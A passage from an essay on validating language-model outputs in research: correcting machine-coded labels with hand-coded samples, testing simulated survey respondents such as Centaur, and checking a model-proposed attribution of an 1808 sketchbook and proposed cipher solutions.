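Two of the study's other findings are weaker than they sound. Baumann and colleagues report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. But their regression explained only about 15% of the total variation, and its only measures of prompt design were whether prompts were detailed and whether they included examples. They also found no correlation between error rates and agreement among human coders, but they had removed the texts on which coders disagreed, which left many tasks with perfect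 agreement.

The political scientist should choose her models and prompts before she sees any results, run several combinations and publish all of them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, say researchers should report at least the model, the date, how they accessed it, the settings and the full prompt. If the gap between parties appears under only one prompt, she shouldn't believe it. A gap that appears under every prompt is more credible, but every model may still be miscoding criticism of ministers as populism.

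### Do reasoning models code better?

Baumann and colleagues limited each answer to 20 tokens, which left no room for a reasoning trace, and nearly all the models on ContentBench were non-reasoning models. Later tests give only modest support to the hope that newer reasoning models have solved the problem.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 18 social science coding tasks. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of each category's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives earlier results for RoBERTa-large, a small language model that other researchers had trained on human labels for each task.

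| Task | Best language model | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Misinformation | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Emotion | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Implicit hate | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Empathy | 31.4 | 71.6 |

On empathy, every language model scored below the 33.3 expected from guessing. RoBERTa's score shows that the labels contain a pattern a model can learn, so the prompt may not have conveyed how the original coders applied their scale. A researcher who picked the newest model and skipped validation would not have known that it did worse than guessing.

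Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons before answering. Their results therefore don't show whether more reasoning would have helped.

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with several ways of prompting for reasoning. On large models, simple step-by-step prompts typically improved results by 1% to 3%, while some methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. The effect on small models was inconsistent. On a sarcasm test, step-by-step prompting raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 from 32 to 53 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 62 to 52. The study limited reasoning traces to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model.

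In *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), a study of sentiment in financial texts, direct answers matched human labels better than step-by-step ones. The gap was widest on the easy cases, where the human annotators agreed most. However, *MDAF* (2026), a paper on coding foreign policy texts, cites research suggesting that reasoning helps with complex codebooks. This is plausible because a codebook with exceptions and conditions gives the model steps to work through, while judging the tone of a sentence mostly doesn't.

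The political scientist can test two effort settings on labelled posts she has set aside for development. Suppose higher effort corrects 18 labels but introduces 12 errors. If the two settings were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 36% of the time, so she has no good reason to pay for higher effort.

### Correcting the estimate

A better model would make fewer errors, but the political scientist can also correct for them. The 500 hand-coded posts are enough to estimate how much the errors bias her result, and she can then subtract that bias.

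| | Coders say populist | Coders say not populist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says populist | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Model says not populist | 10 | 330 | 340 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | 500 |

The model marked 32% of these posts and the coders marked 26%, so the model's share is too high by about 6 points. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls this correction the rectifier, and adds it to the model's estimate for the large collection:

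corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) is the model's label for a post and y is the coders' label; each is 1 if the post is populist and 0 if it is not. The first sum runs over the N = 10,000 posts without human labels, and the second runs over the n = 500 posts with them. The result is 30% + (26% − 32%) = 24%.

For the margin of error, each false positive in the sample counts as −1, each miss as +1 and each correct label as 0. With 40 false positives and 10 misses, these differences have a mean of −0.06 and a variance of 50/500 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The model's labels on the 10,000 posts have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The 95% margin is therefore

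1.96 × √(0.21/10,000 + 0.0964/500) = 0.029

or about 2.9 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 500 hand-coded posts, so machine-coding another 10,000 would barely help.

If she used only the coders' labels, she would get 26%, give or take about 3.8 points. To reach a margin of 2.9 points that way, she would need about 900 hand-coded posts. The estimates differ because the model marked 32% of the sample but only 30% of the main collection. The sample probably contains slightly too many populist posts by chance, and the method adjusts for that.

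To compare parties, she has to calculate the correction separately for each. Suppose the sample contains 250 posts from each side, with five false positives and five misses among the government posts, and 35 false positives and five misses among the opposition posts. The government's share stays at 24%, while the opposition's falls by 30/250, or 12 points, from 36% to 24%. This removes the false gap, which subtracting 6 points from both sides would have left unchanged.

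But the margin of error on the gap between parties is now about 5.6 points. The model still helps, since hand-coding alone would give about 7.7, but the study couldn't reliably detect a real gap of 4 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 2,400 hand-coded posts. The 500 posts are enough to estimate an overall share but too few to detect a small difference between parties, which illustrates why Argyle and colleagues advise researchers to define what they want to infer before they decide how to validate a model.

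### Using corrected labels in a regression

A regression needs a value for every post, which design-based supervised learning provides. In its simplest form, the researcher draws the posts for hand-coding from the main collection and replaces each label with

machine label + (coders' label − machine label) / chance of selection

Posts that nobody hand-coded keep the machine label. If she draws 500 of the 10,000 posts at random, each post has a one-in-20 chance of being selected. A false positive then becomes 1 − 20, or −19, and a miss becomes 0 + 20, or 20. These values make no sense for any single post, but they average out correctly. With 40 false positives and 10 misses, the total is 3,000 − 800 + 200 = 2,400, or 24% of the 10,000 posts. She can then run a linear regression of these values on party, year and region.

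The method also allows uneven sampling, which is useful when a category is rare. She could hand-code one in 12 of the posts that the model marked and one in 28 of the rest, as long as she divides by each post's chance of being selected. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on 18 social science tasks and found little bias. The confidence intervals contained the right value about as often as they should.

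### When correction is worse than hand-coding

A bad model can make the corrected estimate less precise than the coders' labels alone. In the populism example, this would happen if the model disagreed with the coders on more than about 92 of the 500 posts, instead of 50, with the same overall bias. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the model. For a simple share, this means adding a weight λ:

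corrected share = coders' share + λ × (machine share of the 10,000 − machine share of the 500)

Setting λ = 1 gives the 24% from before, and λ = 0 gives the coders' 26%. A λ of about 0.69 gives the most precise estimate here, 24.6%, give or take about 2.6 points. She should check what the weight means in her software. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a version in which the weight multiplies the correction instead, so 0 gives the uncorrected 30% and 0.5 gives 27%. In that version, any weight below 1 leaves some of the bias in place.

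*PPI++* presents a method intended to produce confidence intervals that always improve on those from hand-coding alone. But in tests by Baumann and colleagues, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction led to false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Correcting the estimates sharply reduced this rate, in some cases to the intended 5%, but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

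These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The guarantee in *PPI++* holds for large samples, while many of the tests used a few hundred labels or fewer, and the models were weaker than current ones. Researchers who use uncorrected labels also find more real differences partly because they report more differences overall, including false ones. Still, a researcher can't assume that adding a model's labels to her hand-coded sample will help much. She should report the hand-coded estimate next to the corrected one, and decide in advance which is her main result.

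### What the correction assumes

The hand-coded posts must be a random sample of the collection, or at least a sample in which every post had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the researcher hand-codes only posts from an election year, the correction will be right for that year but may be wrong for others.

Labels that a model reports with high confidence also need checking by hand. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each category instead of text. On the median task, its labels with at least 90% confidence were right only 81.5% of the time. On empathy, the figure was 38.3%, barely above what giving the same answer every time would achieve. If a researcher hand-codes only the low-confidence posts, the correction can't account for errors in the confident labels. She can check doubtful posts more often than the rest, but she has to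 check some of each and weight them to account for the different sampling rates.

The sample must also not be used to choose the model or the prompt, a point *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* makes in a more general form. If it is, the correction will be too small. The model has to stay the same too. If the company updates it halfway through the job, a correction based on the old version may not fit the new one.

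As with the Essex letters, the margins above will also be too narrow if a few politicians wrote most of the posts.

### When the human coders are wrong

The correction moves the estimate towards the one we would get if the coders had coded every text. If the coders are wrong, the corrected estimate will be wrong in the same way, and the confidence interval won't reflect that error.

Suppose the coders miss a fifth of the populist posts because they don't recognise certain slogans, but never label other posts populist. If the true share is 30%, they will find 24%, and the correction will move the model's estimate from 30%, which was right, to 24%. Labelling 5,000 posts instead of 500 would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

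Equal error rates in both directions don't cancel out either. If the coders mislabel 5% of populist posts and 5% of the others, a true share of 21% becomes 0.21 × 0.95 + 0.79 × 0.05, or about 24%. The false positives outnumber the misses because there are far more non-populist posts. Coders may also share the model's bias. If they too read attacks on ministers as populism, the false gap between parties will remain after the correction.

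The coders should finish before they see the model's output, because an experiment that Haman cites found that a model's suggestions changed people's labels. For the same reason, she shouldn't ask the coders to reconsider only the 50 posts on which they disagreed with the model. Any label they changed would move towards the model's, and errors that the coders and the model shared would stay hidden. If she wants a second look, an expert who sees neither label should relabel a random sample that includes posts on which the coders and the model agreed.

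Coders sometimes disagree about what populism is, and more checking won't settle that. In that case, the researcher can calculate the corrected share separately with each coder's labels. If one coder's definition gives 22% and another's gives 29%, she should publish both figures, because an average would hide that the answer depends on the definition.

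## Testing simulated survey respondents and experimental subjects

A simulated respondent is a model prompted to answer a survey or take part in an experiment as a described person would. Its answers are harder to check than a model's label for a politician's post, which a person can check by reading the post. The described person usually doesn't exist, so a researcher has to compare many simulated answers with answers from real people and decide which features of the two sets need to agree.

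### How a model answers for other people

The cheapest method is to give the model a prompt such as "You are a 54-year-old nurse from Leeds who left school at 16. How much do you trust the courts, from 1 to 7?" The researcher repeats the question with other descriptions until she has a sample that resembles the population. She can also take the descriptions from real survey records, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) does, and compare each simulated answer with the real respondent's.

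The alternative is fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, on records of human choices. This raises the probability the model assigns to whatever each participant chose, including mistakes, whereas training for reasoning usually rewards correct answers.

Real 54-year-old nurses disagree with one another about the courts. If a model's answer depends almost entirely on the description of the respondent, its simulated nurses will all agree, and the differences between nurses and farmers will look sharper than they are. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) calls this problem over-determination. It tested two models with 14,000 descriptions and 15 questions, and found the same pattern in both.

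### What has to match

Suppose a researcher asks real and simulated respondents the question about courts, and both groups average 4.1. In both groups, graduates score 0.3 points higher than everyone else, and only the spread of the answers differs.

| | Humans | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Difference between graduates and others | 0.3 | 0.3 |
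| Standardized effect (difference / standard deviation) | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| People needed per group | 565 | 63 |

The last row shows the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A researcher who trusted the model and recruited 63 people per group would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the real difference.

Too little variation in simulated answers can also inflate correlations. A correlation equals the slope of the regression line times the standard deviation of the predictor, divided by that of the outcome. Suppose the slope and the predictor's standard deviation are the same in both samples, but the outcome's standard deviation is a third as large among simulated respondents. A correlation of 0.2 among humans then becomes 0.6 among simulated respondents.

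The researcher also has to check subgroups, because a model can match the overall average while swapping the averages for graduates and non-graduates. In an experiment, the simulated difference between conditions has to match the real one. A model could be a point too high in both conditions and still get the treatment effect right, or match the overall average and show no effect. Unpublished experiments make the best tests, since a model's training data may include the results of published ones.

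### BehaviorBench

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 12 tasks, using records of economic games, a 50-question personality test, research papers and economics contests. It scored predictions about individuals separately from predictions about populations.

The models were poor at predicting individuals' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did best when given a person's demographics and one personality question with five possible answers, picking the person's actual answer 32.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 reached 49.0% when it could also see the person's other 49 answers.

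To test simulated populations, the team measured how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to move to match the human distribution. The best result on each task was, on average, 4.6 times as far from the human answers as a random resample of those answers. The table shows the average results for seven of the leading models across nine tasks.

| Model | Error in the average, in human standard deviations | Spread as a share of human spread |
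|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Centaur | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate averages but the narrowest spread, which would make the graduates' effect of 0.17 look like 0.31. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, came close to the human spread. However, the spread figures are averages over tasks, so Centaur's 0.93 could combine too narrow a spread on one task with too wide a spread on another.

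Centaur came second of the 20 models on populations but 18th on individuals. This may be partly because always giving the most common answer can predict individuals better than reproducing the spread of human answers. Suppose 40% of people choose the middle of five answers, 20% choose each answer next to it and 10% choose each extreme. A model with no useful information about individuals will be right 40% of the time if it always picks the middle, but only 26% of the time if it reproduces the human distribution. A researcher who chooses a model for its individual accuracy may therefore choose one that gives everybody the same answer.

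Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a broad mix of human data, which improved their population scores by 46% to 63% and their individual scores by 4% to 12%. But the personality data came from a public online test whose takers had a median age of 22, so good results on that data wouldn't show that a model can stand in for a national sample.

### Does reasoning make simulated people more realistic?

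*Synthetic Personalities* reports the most encouraging result, from a test of three models with and without thinking. Thinking raised the correlation between simulated and real answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but did not clearly change it for Ministral 3. It also raised the variance of Gemma 4's answers from 83% to 93% of the variance in human answers. The best setup reached a correlation of 0.59, which leaves about 65% of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Thinking made the models 3 to 21 times slower.

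Other tests found less benefit from reasoning. The Pew Research Center got similar match rates at low, medium and high reasoning effort, according to *Answering the persona, not the person*. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent gain when Qwen3 models simulated users from long records of their behaviour, and the reasoning traces often contained generic justifications. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of where people first click on a screen, GPT-5.2 with reasoning ranked the options only slightly more like humans than GPT-4.1 did (an agreement of 0.30 against 0.27), and it was less like humans on closed questions. This comparison changed the model as well as the reasoning, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

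There is some reason to expect reasoning models to simulate people poorly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training, the training developers apply after a model has learned to predict text, consistently makes its behaviour less like people's, and that this effect is growing in newer models. Reasoning training is one form of post-training, but the finding doesn't show how much of the decline it causes.

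A reasoning model might also assume that people reason as carefully as it does. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites research suggesting that models assume people are more rational than they are. Many people choose a certain 3 points over an 80% chance of 4, although the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. A model that assumes everyone maximises their average winnings will mispredict these people's choices.

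One of the games in BehaviorBench could expose this mistake. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. If the others average 50, the best choice is about 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best choice is 22, and perfectly rational players who expect each other to be perfectly rational end up at 0. Real players mostly stop well before that, so a model that plays 0 will usually lose. GPT-4.1, which doesn't use reasoning, won 17% of its sessions, while three newer GPT reasoning models won between 8% and 11%. That fits the explanation, but Claude Opus 5 won 16%, and the win rates don't show whether the models lost by picking numbers that were too low.

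### What Centaur predicts

Centaur is the best-known attempt to build a general model of human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 participants made 10.7 million choices. They wrote out every experiment in plain English, with lines such as "You press C and get 0 points", and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses.

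The researchers then tested Centaur on participants it hadn't seen. They scored each model by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, untuned Llama 0.58 and specialised psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

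Centaur also did better than untuned Llama when the team changed an experiment's cover story, gave it a game with three slot machines (Psych-101 has no games with exactly three) or tested it on logical reasoning. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) treats this as evidence that Centaur transfers regularities in human behaviour from one task to another.

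These scores come from predicting one choice at a time, with the person's real earlier choices in the prompt. Simulating a participant is harder because the model has to continue from its own choices. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then plays a second machine 45 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated participant following that rule would never switch machines.

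Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used Centaur to simulate participants in three tasks. In one task, the better of two slot machines became the worse one, and some simulated participants never switched. The team compared this behavior with data from a simple learning model, so the result isn't a direct comparison between Centaur and people.

Their second task did use human data. Participants chose freely between two machines either once or six times, and people explore more when they have six choices because they can use what they learn. Centaur didn't reproduce that effect. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and reported a similar amount of exploration and almost the same average reward as humans (54.1 points against 52.8). A researcher who checked only the average reward would have missed Centaur's failure to reproduce the treatment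 effect, which the experiment was designed to measure. On the third task, a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

Centaur might predict choices from patterns in the sequence of key presses without using the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always press J, or removed everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two tasks when given only the choices.

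Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues and doesn't understand instructions. But they also found that it did significantly better with the original prompt, so it must use some of the information missing from the altered prompts. The order to press J is a weaker test of understanding than it looks, because the prompt went on to show participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor of their behavior should account for their not following the order. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had no response by publication.

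Oh and Gobet (2026) give a better reply in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data and hid different parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. When they replaced what participants saw and the results of participants' choices with generic placeholders, the models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned and did worse than chance. This is strong evidence against the idea that the sequence of choices alone is enough, at least for models trained like Centaur.

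Their other results are less encouraging for anyone planning a new experiment. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one. This comparison is harsh because most of the 14 were smaller than that model, but Oh and Gobet consider fine-tuned models unvalidated beyond the kinds of experiment they were trained on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also found that Llama Maverick, which had no fine-tuning on psychology experiments, came within 0.028 of Centaur's score. The gap was not statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that the two are equal.

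### Predicting a decision and explaining it

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind and as a guide for developing theories. Much of the criticism is about whether prediction can achieve these aims.

Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining what produced it. These are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence. For example, a model could correctly predict the choice of the person who took 3 points for certain and add that she dislikes risk, when she may be drawn to certainty in particular. To find out, a psychologist could offer her a choice between a 25% chance of 3 points and a 20% chance of 4. Both probabilities are a quarter of the original ones, so under standard expected utility theory someone who merely dislikes risk should still choose the chance of 3 points, while someone who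 was drawn to certainty may switch.

Wang would credit a model with an explanation only if researchers state what it is supposed to explain, show that simpler systems couldn't do as well, use a test suited to the claim and limit the conclusion to what they tested. These conditions still apply when a model produces reasoning traces. Researchers have trained models to write traces that help predict risky choices, but a trace can help the model predict without describing how the person decided. Causal tests inside the model wouldn't show how the person decided either, because they concern only the model's computation.

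In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur proposes no mental mechanism. A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if the data contained it. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also argues that Centaur only continues a story about someone taking part in an experiment, rather than taking part itself.

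In the commentary *Centaur*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues point out that the model also lacks basic human limits and so behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations. In tests, they found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

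The first of two good replies is that a simulator doesn't have to explain anything to be useful. Namazova and colleagues note that AlphaFold is very useful even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Their objection to Centaur is that it doesn't yet simulate people well enough.

The second is that theorists can use a good predictor to measure how much they have left to explain. Binz and colleagues did this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They prompted DeepSeek-R1 to describe the participants' strategy, and its output suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, which was better than the strategies in the original study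 but far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In these cases, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that weighed both considerations scored 71.7. The team wrote this rule after seeing where the first one failed, so the new rule needs a test on new participants. Still, Centaur helped the team find a hypothesis about how people decide. This success is compatible with Wang's argument because the explanation is in the new rule, which a psychologist can read and try to refute.

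### Piloting a questionnaire and replacing its respondents

A researcher can use simulated respondents to improve a questionnaire without trusting their answers. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that runs a draft study on simulated participants and searches their reasoning traces for signs that they interpreted a question in different ways. For example, one participant might take "family" in a question about lending money to mean the household, while another includes cousins abroad. The researcher can then see that the question is ambiguous and fix it, whether or not the traces show how the model reached its answers and however many real people would think of the cousins.

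The main risk is that simulated participants will miss problems that real ones would find, so a pilot with a few real people is still worthwhile. *What Would GPT Click* found that reasoning can make simulated comments less varied, although in one case GPT-5.2 reproduced real users' misunderstanding of some labels.

Replacing participants requires much stronger evidence. The researcher needs human answers to similar questions from the same population. She should decide in advance how closely the simulated averages, spread, subgroup results and correlations have to match the human ones. If she wants to estimate a treatment effect, she needs human results from comparable experiments. If she has a random sample of human answers to her own questions, she can also use it to correct the simulated estimates, as with machine-coded texts.

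Some uses that sound like piloting also need this evidence. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to estimate a planned study's statistical power, the chance that it will detect a real effect. Power depends on the size of the effect and the spread of the answers, and human data is the better source for both where it is available.

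## Verifying a single archival finding

A historian can confirm a single finding without knowing how often the model is right if it points her to a document she can read for herself. The document can then serve as the evidence. For example, when GPT-6.2 Astra proposed an artist for an anonymous 1808 sketchbook, it also suggested how to test its answer.

### The sketchbook at Yale

Yale's Beinecke Library bought the sketchbook from an antiquarian dealer in 2020 and put it online. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings in pencil, ink or watercolour. The drawings show a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Hundreds of boats and canoes made that trip every year, so the artist could have been any of several thousand people.

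Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, came across the book in 2022 and spent many hours trying to identify the artist. He got early access to Astra in late October 2026 and gave it images of the pages. His prompt, which Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric* prints in Romanian, mentioned Kendall and Berczy, two people he had wondered about. After 22 minutes and one second, the model instead named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat who had fled the Revolution and become a British army officer.

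unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026) describes the search. The model used the dated drawings to rule out Kendall and Berczy, then turned to the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur merchant. Frobisher noted Chabot's departure from Lachine on 6 June 1808, according to Centrum.cz's *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut. Rozhodl jediný zápis*. A collection of letters published about a century ago led the model to Fort St. Joseph on Lake Huron, which appears in the sketchbook. Finally, a footnote in Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis on exiled French noble families mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey. Cleveland State University had the diary on microfilm, and the model suggested ordering a copy.

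At least part of this account comes from the model, which Humphries asked to explain how it had found Chabot. Who drew the pictures does not depend on whether that explanation is true.

According to Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), Humphries had never heard of Chabot and at first suspected that the model had made him up, but he ordered the scans anyway.

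### What the diary proves

Humphries described the results in posts on X, which the conservative commentary site Twitchy reproduced in *She MAD! Howard Prof Trashes Fellow Historian's Discovery* (2026). The diary's handwriting matched the sketchbook's captions, and Chabot's itinerary matched its dated drawings. On 18 June 1808, after his canoe reached Fort St. Joseph, Chabot wrote "I took a sketch" and described the view of the fort that appears in one of the drawings.

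The itinerary is the weakest of these. Anyone else in Chabot's canoe would have been in the same places on the same days. The model also chose Chabot partly because other records put him on the right route at the right time, so treating the whole match as new evidence would count some of it twice.

The handwriting distinguishes Chabot from his companions, if whoever wrote the captions also drew the pictures. But Humphries knew whose diary he was reading when he made the comparison, and he was hoping for an answer. It would be better to give a handwriting expert the captions and several travellers' diaries from the period without saying which diary was Chabot's.

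The diary entry of 18 June is the best evidence because it connects Chabot to drawing a particular view. The diary was on microfilm and the model had worked from online sources, so the model had probably not read it. The entry was therefore a real test of the model's hypothesis, because it could have placed Chabot somewhere else that day or described the fort without mentioning a sketch.

A rough calculation shows how much these checks can achieve. Suppose that before the scans arrived, a sceptical colleague gave Chabot a 5% chance of being the artist, which is odds of 1 to 19. If he was the artist, she would expect both the handwriting and the entry to match. If he wasn't, she thinks the handwriting would still look the same in one case out of 20, and the diary would still describe him sketching that view in one case out of 50. If the two matches are independent, the odds become

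(1 × 20 × 50) to 19, or about 53 to 1

which is a probability of 98%. If she disregards the handwriting because the comparison wasn't blind, the odds are 50 to 19, or about 72%. All these numbers are invented, and she may prefer others, but none of them is the model's accuracy. Her opinion of the model affects only the 5% she started with.

Two other contemporaries, Frobisher in his note and the fur trader George Nelson in his journal, help to establish that Chabot made the journey. Qubit reports that Nelson wrote of hearing that a Count Chabot had visited Fort William. Nelson's remark is hearsay, and neither man mentions a sketchbook, but both wrote independently of Chabot's diary.

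### What others have confirmed

On 27 November, unwire.hk reported that a Yale librarian had welcomed the find but that the university had taken no official action on the attribution. Two days later, the Russian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) noted that the catalogue still listed the artist as unknown and that nobody had published an independent scholarly check. The attribution to Chabot is therefore well supported, but only one historian has made it, and others still need to examine it.

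Ana Lucia Araujo, a historian at Howard University, objected on X that this was a discovery only for someone who didn't study the period or know French sources. Humphries replied that Chabot's family was well known in French history but that, to his knowledge, nobody had cited the diary in work on the Canadian fur trade or connected Chabot with the sketchbook. He offered to correct the record if he was wrong.

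This is mostly a dispute about novelty, which the diary can't settle. Humphries needed one good document to show that Chabot drew the fort, but to show that no scholar had made the connection before, he would have to search all the scholarship on the subject, in French as well as English. A single forgotten article could refute him, so about the most anyone can say is that, to their knowledge, the connection is new.

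The number of dated drawings also needs checking. Humphries wrote on X that there were "only four dated and labelled images", but unwire.hk reports three, as does Obozrevatel's *ШІ розгадав 200-річну історичну "загадку" за 22 хвилини*, which draws on his interview with Business Insider. Each date could reveal a contradiction between the diary and the sketchbook, so a reviewer should count the dated drawings in Yale's scans and look up each date in the diary. Antena 3 reports that one drawing shows the Chaudière falls, near modern Ottawa, on 8 June and another shows the mouth of the Rivière Creuse on 11 June. Both dates fit a traveller who left Lachine on the 6th and reached Fort St. Joseph on the 18th.

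Counting news reports won't resolve the discrepancy. Antena 3 was retelling an article in *La Repubblica*, and other outlets relied on Humphries' newsletter or interviews with him. The reports, in half a dozen languages, therefore amount to a single source, and some contain copying errors.

### One success doesn't give a success rate

Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, presents the find as a sign that the model can research open historical problems from end to end. The diary supports the narrower claim that the model did most of the work on this problem. Humphries chose the question, obtained the microfilm and made the comparisons.

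He had also tried the model on other documents from the fur trade. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, 200 yılı aşan gizemi çözdü*, which draws on a TechCrunch interview, reports that the model made cautious guesses about who wrote some of them, and Punto Informatico's *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti* says that it often responded with cautious hypotheses. Neither article gives a count or says how many of the guesses were right. These cases aren't necessarily failures, though, because a cautious guess may be the correct response to thin evidence.

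Without a full list of the documents he tried, nobody can calculate a success rate. Even if the sketchbook had been the only one, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. People also tend to hear only about the attempts that worked. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each puzzle and a historian gives it ten, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Thousands of historians trying one puzzle each would produce many successes to report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted this one, and a company has little reason to publicise its model's failures.

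To estimate the rate, Humphries could list 50 anonymous documents in advance, run the model on all of them and record every result as confirmed, refuted or unresolved. He would have to include some whose authors he already knew from unpublished evidence, because if all 50 were true mysteries, 45 might stay unresolved.

The model could still be useful for this kind of work even with a low success rate. Humphries told Business Insider that a person could have done the research, but the documents mentioned hundreds of people, and each would have needed checking. He thought this would take years, whereas checking one name required a roll of microfilm. If nine out of ten leads were wrong and each took a day to rule out, a historian would still spend far less time than by checking every name.

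### Ciphers as cases that check themselves

A proposed solution to a historical cipher is also easy to check. The two ciphers that UNIAN reported had gone unread for 217 and 373 years, but a historian can apply a proposed key to the text by hand and see whether the result makes sense.

How convincing this is depends on the length of the message. Take a simple cipher in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. It has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, and picking one of them takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits of information. English text is predictable enough that each letter rules out about 3.2 bits' worth of keys. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the message needs roughly

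88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

before only one key is likely to give sensible English. With ten letters, many keys will produce something readable, and a solver can find almost any message she hopes for. With 300, a wrong key that yields coherent sentences is out of the question for practical purposes.

Diplomats and generals often used harder systems, with several symbols for each letter and special codes for names. These systems have more possible keys, so it takes a longer text to confirm a solution. A code for a name is particularly doubtful if it appears only once. Suppose the solution reads "send the troops to 214" and the model decodes 214 as Madrid. Lisbon would fit equally well, so the destination remains a guess even if the rest of the decipherment is certain.

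The solver can also make a bad key look good by allowing exceptions, such as misspellings, skipped symbols or a change of language halfway through. The best protection is to work out the key from half the message and then apply it, unchanged, to the other half. A perfect decipherment establishes only what the sender wrote, so a historian who reads a general's report of 5,000 enemy dead still has to ask how the general got that number.

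### Invented and misattributed citations

Readers can't verify most historical claims from the text alone, so they rely on citations. The two main citation errors a model can make are inventing a source and citing a real source that doesn't support the claim.

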